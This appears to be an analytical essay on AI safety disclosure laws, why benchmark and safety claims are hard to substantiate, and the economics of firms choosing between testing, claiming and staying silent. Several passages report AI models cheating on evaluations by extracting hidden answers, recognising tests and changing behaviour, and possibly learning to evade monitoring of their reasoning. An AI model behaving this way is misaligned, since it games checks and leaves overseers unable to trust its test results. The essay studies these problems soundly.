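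| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Yes, when answering the regulator's requests | Yes, developers must evaluate their models | No, though the code generally expects outside evaluators to take part | No |

### What a developer can still leave out

In California, a large developer that removes the sentence about biological weapons must still summarise its risk assessments and their results, and the ban on misleading statements applies to that summary. If a company had tested for biological risk under its framework and found a serious problem, it could not lawfully omit the result or describe it as reassuring.

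A very short summary may be enough to satisfy the statute, such as: "We assessed the model for biological risk using automated tests and expert review. It did not reach our threshold for additional safeguards." This reports an assessment and a result, but it omits how many experts took part, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how close the model came to the threshold. The developer also chose the threshold. If the framework defines it as "significant assistance to a capable actor", even the developer's own staff might disagree about whether a particular result crosses it.

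The laws regulate redactions more tightly than omissions. A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But these rules cover only material removed from a document, so a developer that never put the number of experts in its summary doesn't have to note that the number is missing. A developer that wants to withhold an embarrassing detail is therefore better off writing a short summary than redacting a long one. The Illinois auditor may still be able to ask for the detail, because the law also grants access to other materials that the auditor reasonably needs.

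None of the state laws requires executives to talk about catastrophic risk outside the mandated documents. In *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, contributors worried that the ban on misleading statements would give companies a reason to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. The concern is plausible because the ban covers alarming statements as well as reassuring ones, so a chief executive who exaggerated a danger could in theory break it. But the exception protects sincere and reasonable warnings, and the contributors gave no example of a company that had stopped discussing the subject.

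A developer can also avoid the public report by not releasing the model. The duty to publish begins when the company makes a model available to others, and access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. California legislators considered making developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but settled on confidential summaries, which large developers normally send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, state officials will receive a summary of any risk assessment it makes of that use, but customers and investors may not be told anything about those risks.

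## Why safety and capability claims are hard to prove

None of the frontier AI laws specifies a test that would prove a claim about a model, and legislators had few good tests to choose from. A capability claim is usually based on a test score, which depends on both the model and how the test was run. Safety claims are harder to prove because they are claims that something won't happen.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

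OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for the model that day, 99.9% and 62.7%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the record of a long game.

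OpenAI had already seen how much test settings can affect scores with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Changing those two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

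The amount of reasoning the tester allows also affects the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on the highest. With OpenAI's tools, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including "none". The scoring rule matters too. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so a score of 99.9% does not mean that Astra solved 99.9% of the games. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

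OpenAI could lawfully advertise either of Astra's scores, since ARC Prize measured both. If it advertises the 99.9%, it needs to state clearly that the model used OpenAI's own tools. With that qualification, the 99.9% may be the more useful score for customers who will use the same tools. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the qualification in a footnote, which explains that the company changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". A regulator might doubt that readers of the headline would find the footnote.

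The post's results table is harder to defend. It compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. A reader would credit the new model with the whole improvement, when some of it came from the harness. OpenAI could have compared Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain.

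### METR's three time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI model can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

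| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, as the estimate is beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of its estimates of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours a robust measurement. An advertisement that "METR measured a time horizon of 270 hours" would therefore claim a level of proof that METR expressly declined to give. The same is true of 71 hours, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI could probably advertise 11.3 hours if it also disclosed the interval, the treatment of cheating and METR's doubts, though it might reasonably decide that the result was not worth advertising.

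The 11.3-hour figure counts every cheating attempt as a failure, although nobody knows whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. It may therefore understate what the model can do, which makes it cautious as a sales claim but risky as a safety claim. A developer that cited it to show that its model can't work alone for long would be relying on the method most favourable to its case.

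### Flawed questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability for some time. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and passes if its solution satisfies tests it can't see.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they would reject a correct solution that used another name. The flawed problems make up about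 16% of the full set. Flaws may be less common among the unaudited problems, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 had not solved reliably.

These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. The models it tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions, sometimes word for word, so they had evidently seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. Nobody knows how large either error is for a given model, so a developer can't simply correct the model's score.

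OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

A developer whose model passes 80% of SWE-bench Verified can still say so, as long as it identifies the version and harness, which vary between testers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, uses only 484 of the 500 problems and a harness that Epoch upgraded in February 2026. But the developer would struggle to substantiate "solves 80% of real coding problems", which is how many buyers would understand the score. Under an order like Workado's, which applies each time the company repeats a claim, a coding claim that was reasonable in 2024 might have become unlawful to repeat after the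 audit.

### When a weak test makes a model look safe

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out the best a model can do. A developer advertising a capability wants good elicitation because it raises the score, but one trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability has the opposite incentive.

Suppose that ARC-AGI-3 measured skill at planning attacks, and that a developer's safety framework required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70%. Astra would score below that threshold with the standard harness and far above it with OpenAI's tools. The developer could truthfully report the lower score, and readers would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

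Safeguards can hide a capability in a similar way. If the developer tests only the version that refuses dangerous requests, a low score may reflect the refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues cite researchers who warn that such tests make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses its safeguards.

Academic papers can also give a misleading picture of what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 112,303 records of papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used an AI system to select 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They then used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to compare the most capable model in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing.

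The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which can greatly affect their performance. Of the papers on such models that were available in full text, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

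The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers didn't state when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because authors who report dates are more likely to use recent models, or because many of the other tests took place earlier than assumed, when the models were less outdated. The study doesn't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because nobody repeated the tests with better models.

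Still, a developer should be careful about citing such a paper in a model card, because a finding that "AI gives novices little help in the laboratory" may describe a weak model with its reasoning switched off. That finding would be poor evidence for a safety claim about a new model, much as Ashley & Martin's old clinical results were poor evidence for its claim of a 98% success rate.

### How many clean tests are enough?

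Suppose a developer uses good elicitation, sends its model 300 dangerous requests and gets no dangerous answers. The developer can easily calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate from this result, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Let p be the share of dangerous requests that the model would answer. If the test requests are independent and typical of those the model will receive, each one has a probability of 1 − p of producing no dangerous answer. The probability that all n requests pass is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, the developer looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

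(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no dangerous answers in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous answers is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. To support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single dangerous answer raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need roughly 470 trials to support "below 1%".

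The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were above the limit, at least 95% of tests of this size would produce a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit.

Even a low failure rate can matter when many people use a model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If a model received a million dangerous requests, a failure rate of 1% would produce 10,000 dangerous answers, and a rate of 0.01% would produce 100.

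The rule is useful for reading claims of 0%. In the launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A very small test could support the claim that Astra did better. If Astra's true rate were also 48%, the chance of 20 clean trials would be about 2 in a million. But 20 clean trials would leave an upper limit of about 14% on its true rate, so they couldn't show that Astra never exceeds its authority.

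Proving a small improvement requires a much larger test. On another of OpenAI's tests, which measured how often models circumvent restrictions, Astra scored 0.00% and Sol 0.29%. If every trial counted equally, Sol must have had at least about 340 trials, because one failure in fewer trials would give a higher rate. If Astra had 340 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate would be about 0.9%, too high to show that Astra was better than Sol. With 10,000 such trials, the limit would be 0.03%, and the improvement would be clear.

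Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test run with no failures should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader is unsure whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes 520 tests without a failure, that result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. So a benchmark of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

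Skilled testers may provide much stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. In an example from Kaur, a team would break an unsafe model's safeguards 90% of the time and a safe model's 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team to break the safeguards provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test for failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented, and a developer would need a way to estimate them for its own testers. Even so, a regulator that only counted trials would miss the difference in strength of evidence.

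### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If a developer writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts. But if the model treats all versions of a request alike, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

Combining safeguards raises a similar problem. Suppose a model and a separate filter each miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. If their failures were independent, fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests would get past both. But a request disguised as a question about vaccine research might get past both for the same reason. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports an earlier result that if failures may be linked in any way, testing the parts separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

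The formula also assumes that the test requests are typical of those the model will receive. The developer of a medical chatbot can reasonably aim for this by collecting ordinary patients' questions. Attackers, however, choose requests they expect to work and try something else when one fails. If 1 in 1,000 ways of wording a request gets through, a random test would measure a failure rate of 0.1%. But once an attacker posts a working version online, others can copy it, and the model's failure rate on their requests could approach 100%.

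A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

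If a model behaves well only when a request looks like a test, running 30,000 more tests won't reveal the problem. The results will accurately measure how the model behaves in tests, but the developer will learn little about how it behaves in use. More realistic tests should help, though the developer would then have to show that the model hadn't recognised them as tests.

Good results can be difficult to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If future models appeared to misbehave much less often, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Developers can look for signs of evasion in a model's written reasoning. But when OpenAI tested models by asking them to evade monitoring, it found Astra's reasoning harder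 to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI thinks, however, that Astra still struggles to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

### Five types of safety claim

The paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues proposes rules for NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. It sorts safety claims into five types and lists what an outsider would need in order to check each one:

| Type of claim | Example | What an outsider needs |
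|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a named test | The prompts, the method of judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact model version |
| Improvement from training | A training method reduces toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the system that scored answers during training, the test procedure and the original model |
| Result of attacks by testers | Outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold | The testing protocol, the scope of the test, and the threshold and reasons for it |
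| Control | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and methods of the assessment, the testers' qualifications and the scoring criteria |

Claims about refusal rates are the easiest to check, because an outsider with the prompts and the model could run the test again. To check the claim about training, the outsider would also need the model as it was before the training. When the claim is that a risk is "low", two experts might disagree even with complete records.

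Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers provide the least evidence for the claims that matter most. They report that developers almost never publish the protocol behind a finding that a model does not help with weapons, or their reasons for the threshold. The table in their position paper gives a general judgement about current practice and does not count how many developers withhold each item.

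Model cards often combine several types of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of its three new models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks from the models' cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. A regulator would assess the first claim by comparing the test results with OpenAI's definition of "High". To assess the second, the regulator would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine.

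Outside testing may support a weaker claim than the developer makes. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI would need other evidence for its claim that the model did not reach the lower "High" threshold. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark results and on the general trend in AI progress, because it did not trust its time horizon measurements for this model.

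### Tests that developers can't publish

When details of a test could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, which would add a statement to the published report. Readers would then know that somebody else had seen the evidence, but they still couldn't judge it themselves.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But its engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the problems, the hidden tests and the official solutions. If a developer's private questions about pathogens had flaws as serious as the ones that audit found, outsiders could not find them.

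Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when a developer has changed a familiar test. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but readers can't compare the new score with earlier ones without a good description of what changed.

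Developers can also limit what outside testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

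A regulator with legal powers could demand the full records, so secrecy need not prevent enforcement. The regulator would still have to find experts who could assess them, and could not rely on a wider group of researchers to notice mistakes. If even confidential review is impossible, Vishwarupe and colleagues would require the developer to make a narrower claim. For example, the developer could mention its secret test as background but could not use it to declare the model below a danger threshold.

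### What a developer can prove today

A developer can prove a claim about a particular test, such as "the model refused 990 of our 1,000 requests". It can also prove that one model scored higher than another if it tested both under the same conditions. These claims are useful to buyers if the developer explains the test conditions and doesn't imply much more than the test showed.

Some broader claims can be proved, but the testing is expensive. A developer could support the claim that "fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary medical questions receives a dangerous answer" if doctors reviewed about 30,000 typical answers and found none dangerous. To test whether a model helps people make weapons, the developer could recruit volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making one, and give half of them the model. If both groups did equally well, that would be evidence that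 the model doesn't help people with similar skills do similar tasks. Even a large trial would not show what an expert could do with the model in a year.

No known test could prove that "nobody can use this model to help build a biological weapon". The developer would have to rule out every attacker and every method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A developer also cannot prove by testing alone that a model will behave the same way when nothing in its input indicates a test. However good the measurements are, a claim that "the remaining risk is acceptable" also depends on a decision about whose safety counts and how much danger those people should have to bear.

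One reproducible, successful attack would disprove the claim that nobody can misuse a model, but no number of failed attacks could prove it. Under a substantiation duty, even a careful developer would therefore have to drop the claim or replace it with a narrower one, such as "twelve biologists tried to misuse the model for three weeks and did not succeed".

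## How a firm chooses between testing, claiming and staying silent

When a developer drops a claim, readers may notice and suspect that it is hiding something. Economists have found that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone makes firms reveal almost everything about their products. Those conditions rarely hold for claims about AI safety, and a substantiation duty can improve disclosure or worsen it.

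### When silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and claim on a guarantee. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by saying "at least seven". Without a label, they conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore discloses the exact number.

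When many sellers can label their boxes to show how full they are, the seller with the fullest box has the most to gain from a label. Once that box has one, buyers expect the others to hold less, so the seller with the next fullest box adds a label too. This continues until only empty boxes are unlabelled, a process economists call unravelling.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may hide any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is hiding something, they assume the worst about whatever is missing, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

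If model cards worked this way, a developer with reassuring results about biological weapons would publish them, and readers would take a card without such results as a warning, so the law would only need to forbid lies.

Grossman limited his result to facts that outsiders can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. His example of a claim that is hard to verify was a doctor claiming to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because "best" is undefined. The claim that a model gives "no meaningful help with biological weapons" is much more like the doctor's claim. Grossman suggested that when buyers can't check quality directly, a seller can offer a warranty against a failure they can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could offer refunds when its coding model fails, but refunds would do little to remedy the harm from a biological attack.

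### Why firms can hide bad news

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive, as the economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, each apple is worth $1, and proving the number costs the seller $10. Sellers with 20 apples or fewer will stay silent. Their boxes hold 10 apples on average, so buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box. A seller with 20 apples would also be left with $10 after paying for proof. If proof costs $50 or more, no seller gains by labelling a box.

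Proving a product's quality to others can cost a firm much more than learning about it. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) attribute a substantial portion of drug makers' spending on certifying new drugs to disclosing quality rather than discovering it. A developer that already knows how its model performed may still have to pay outside reviewers, remove dangerous details and prepare records that a regulator would accept.

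Buyers may also doubt that the seller has any information to disclose, a problem Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose proof is free but half the sellers have never counted their apples. Buyers will pay about $41 for an unlabelled box because it might come from one of these sellers. Sellers who know they have 41 apples or fewer can therefore leave their boxes unlabelled and be mistaken for sellers who haven't counted. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. Similarly, a model card that doesn't mention a trial with volunteers could mean that the trial went badly or that it never took place.

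Limited attention also helps sellers. Milgrom found that if a buyer can absorb only a few results, the seller can report just the best ones. The buyers in his model aren't fooled, because they assume that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported. But they know how many results exist, while the reader of a launch post with eight benchmark scores doesn't know whether the developer ran ten benchmarks or a hundred.

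Disclosure can lower a firm's profits even when it is free and buyers believe it. Hotz and Xiao showed that when rival products differ in several ways, better-informed buyers may become more sensitive to price, which lowers profits for all the firms. A firm with a good product might then prefer not to disclose its quality.

### Why a firm might prefer not to know

If ignorance is an acceptable excuse for silence, a firm might avoid testing to keep that excuse. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will decline to test only if the law requires it to disclose the results. A disclosure mandate can therefore discourage testing, the opposite of what legislators might expect.

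When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can test its product, publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Buyers know this, so if tests are cheap, they assume that a silent firm has tested and failed. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that hasn't tested can truthfully say it has nothing to report, and buyers have less reason to assume it failed.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their risk assessment results but lets them choose most of the tests. This gives a developer that fears an embarrassing result some reason to choose fewer tests.

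Less testing isn't always a loss to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that makes a product more valuable from mere foreknowledge, which can help one side get a better price. He found that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that mandatory disclosure is better when it applies to sellers. But a test that leads a developer to repair a weak safeguard improves the product, so society has a strong interest in it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* also qualifies Shavell's result by finding that if owners know more than buyers even before investigating, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers probably do know more than their customers before testing.

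Larger penalties don't necessarily produce more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of catching the seller makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing.

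### Fines for guessing

A substantiation duty encourages a firm to test, because the firm must find out whether a claim is true before publishing it. A disclosure duty can have the opposite effect, since a firm that tests can't hide bad results.

Companies in Canada have argued that the duty is redundant because the law already bans false claims, and two of them used this argument to challenge it as an unjustified limit on free speech. The Competition Tribunal accepted one challenge in 2006, after the government offered almost no evidence in defence of the duty, and rejected the other in *Imperial Brush*. *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims* (Corts, 2013) analyses mathematically whether the duty is redundant. Corts was not neutral, since he had testified for the Commissioner of Competition on the constitutional challenge in *Imperial Brush*, but his reasoning is easy to check.

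Suppose a firm is 95% sure that its product is good. Claiming so would earn it 10, and a conclusive test costs 2. If the test fails, the firm makes no claim, so testing earns 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 on average. Suppose also that the law punishes only false claims, with an expected fine of 10. An untested claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the firm does better by claiming without testing, which earns 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5 on average.

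This firm would test only if the fine for a false claim exceeded 50. If the firm were 99% sure, the fine would have to exceed 210. As Corts showed, no fine for false claims is large enough to make every firm test, because a sufficiently confident firm expects never to pay it. A fine for lacking proof can deter even a confident firm, because a firm that guesses knows it has broken the rule. With an expected fine of 10 for lack of proof, guessing earns nothing and the firm tests.

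Very large fines for false claims also make less confident firms pay for tests that tell buyers little of value. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, argued that society may sometimes do better to let firms make "speculative claims" than to make them pay to find out. A duty to test could be similarly wasteful when everyone can predict the result. However, his 2013 analysis measured the gains to buyers and sellers, which leaves out most of the people a biological attack would harm, and including them strengthens the case for testing.

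Corts assumed that a regulator who investigates can tell for certain whether a firm tested its product. A regulator examining a biological safety claim can usually tell that some testing took place, but may have no reliable way to decide whether the testing was adequate.

### Compliance with an unclear standard

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard reference on how firms respond when they don't know what a court will require. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), uses the example of a railway whose trains throw sparks into nearby fields. The railway can spend more on spark arresters, but it doesn't know how much spending a court will consider reasonable.

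This uncertainty affects the railway in two opposing ways. A careless railway might escape liability, which is a reason to spend less. But each extra precaution also makes liability less likely, which is a reason to spend more. Let *x* be the railway's carelessness, *L*(*x*) the expected damage, and *P*(*x*) the chance that a court holds it liable for all the damage. At the level of carelessness that is best for society, the railway's incentive to become slightly more careless is:

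[1 − *P*(*x*)] × *L*′(*x*) − *P*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

*L*′ and *P*′ are the rates at which damage and the chance of liability rise with carelessness. The railway will take too few precautions if the result is positive and too many if it is negative. It may take too many even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

When the penalty is a fixed fine, the incentive to take more care is the fine multiplied by how much that care reduces the chance of punishment. If extra care doesn't reduce that chance, a fine of any size gives no incentive to take it. By the same principle, a substantiation duty gives a developer a reason to test only if testing makes punishment less likely.

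### One claim and three options

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a claim about its model. Publishing is worth V = 10 to the developer. A test costs c = 2, and the developer expects it to succeed. The regulator challenges the claim with probability a. If it does, a tribunal rejects the claim with probability q if the developer tested it and r if it didn't. A rejected claim costs the developer a fine of F = 40. These numbers are only illustrative, and the developer cares only about its average payoff:

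- Test and publish: V − c − aqF
- Publish untested: V − arF
- Stay silent: 0

With a clear method, the tribunal rarely makes mistakes, rejecting 5% of tested claims and 90% of untested ones. With a vague method, it rejects 50% of tested claims and 55% of untested ones, so it can barely tell them apart.

| | Test and publish | Publish untested | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear method, a = 0.5 | 10 − 2 − 1 = **7** | 10 − 18 = −8 | 0 | Test and publish |
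| Vague method, a = 0.5 | 10 − 2 − 10 = −2 | 10 − 11 = −1 | **0** | Stay silent |
| Vague method, a = 0.2 | 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 4.4 = **5.6** | 0 | Publish untested |

Testing beats publishing untested if V − c − aqF is greater than V − arF. The V cancels, leaving:

c < aF(r − q)

The left side is the cost of the test, and the right side is how much testing reduces the expected fine. With a clear method and a 0.5 chance of a challenge (a = 0.5), the test saves 0.5 × 40 × 0.85 = 17, far more than it costs. With a vague method it saves only 1, or 0.4 if the chance of a challenge falls to 0.2. A named method matters because a tribunal can then tell tested claims from untested ones.

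Both vague cases could easily occur in the same market. A well-known developer that expects a challenge would delete its claim, while an obscure one that expects to go unnoticed would publish without testing.

### Why a larger fine may not help

A legislature might respond to untested claims by raising the fine or hiring more investigators. Both increase aF, the expected fine for a claim that is certain to fail if the regulator challenges it. To make testing better than guessing, aF must be greater than c/(r − q). To make testing better than silence, it must be less than (V − c)/q. A value of aF can meet both conditions only if:

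q/r < 1 − c/V

In this example, the right side is 0.8. With the clear method, q/r is about 0.06, so a wide range of penalties will make the developer test. Even if the regulator challenged only one claim in five, the developer would earn 7.6 by testing and 2.8 by publishing untested. With the vague method, q/r is about 0.91, and no combination of fines and enforcement will make the developer test. Once the chance of a challenge passes about 45%, the developer switches from publishing untested to staying silent.

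Putting the burden of proof on the developer doesn't solve this problem if it raises the rejection rates for tested and untested claims together. Suppose the vague tribunal now rejects 70% of tested claims and 75% of untested ones. It is no better at telling them apart, and the developer goes silent once the chance of a challenge passes 33%. The burden of proof could still help if the tribunal can tell from the developer's records which claims were well tested.

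A lenient tribunal isn't enough to make testing the better choice either. If it rejected 5% of tested claims and 10% of untested ones, and the regulator challenged half of all claims, the developer would earn 7 by testing and 8 by guessing. With such a tribunal, though, a much larger fine could make testing the better choice, because a developer that tested would seldom have to pay it. At F = 120, the developer would earn 5 by testing and 4 by guessing.

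A legislature can't judge a tribunal only by how often it makes mistakes. If nearly every developer tests, a tribunal that approved every claim would seldom be wrong, but developers would soon learn that they could skip the tests. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues more generally that the common law's standard of proof doesn't minimise expected error but may give people the strongest incentive to behave well.

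The model also shows why a cautious company might welcome a strict rule. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. Suppose a regulator named a method that raised the cost of testing from 2 to 8. With the clear rejection rates and a = 0.5, the developer would earn 1 by testing, compared with 0 by staying silent under the vague rule. A developer that was earning 5.6 from untested claims would lose by the change and would probably oppose it.

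### Changing the assumptions

The assumption that the test will succeed is generous, especially for safety claims. Let s be the chance of success, and suppose the developer keeps quiet after a failure. With a clear method and a = 0.5, testing earns 9s − 2 on average, so it is worthwhile if s is above about 22%. If the developer must also publish any failure, at a cost of 6 in lost business, its average payoff from testing at s = 0.5 falls from 2.5 to −0.5, and it chooses not to test. To avoid this problem, which Matthews and Postlewaite identified, a law that requires publication of bad results probably has to require the test as well.

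Claims also differ in their value to the developer. With the vague method and a = 0.5, a coding claim worth 15 would earn 4 if published untested and 3 if tested. A safety claim worth 5 would lose money either way. A vague standard could therefore fill launch posts with untested capability claims and remove the more useful statements from safety sections. Even with a clear method, testing and expected fines cost the developer 3, so it would not publish a safety claim worth 2. V also leaves out the claim's value to governments and the public.

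The developer may be able to lower q, the chance of rejection, by testing more. Suppose that, under the vague method, a much larger trial costs 5 and cuts q to 20%. With a = 0.5, publishing earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1, so the developer runs the trial instead of staying silent. Vague standards can therefore produce excessive testing as well as silence. The outcome depends on whether extra testing makes approval noticeably more likely, which a developer may be unable to predict if experts disagree about the type of test as well as its size.

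The regulator might also avoid challenging claims that appear well supported. If it challenged 20% of tested claims and 50% of untested ones, the developer would earn 4 by testing and lose 1 by guessing, even with the vague tribunal. But the regulator would have to see the evidence before deciding which claims to challenge, and have some idea of what good evidence looks like.

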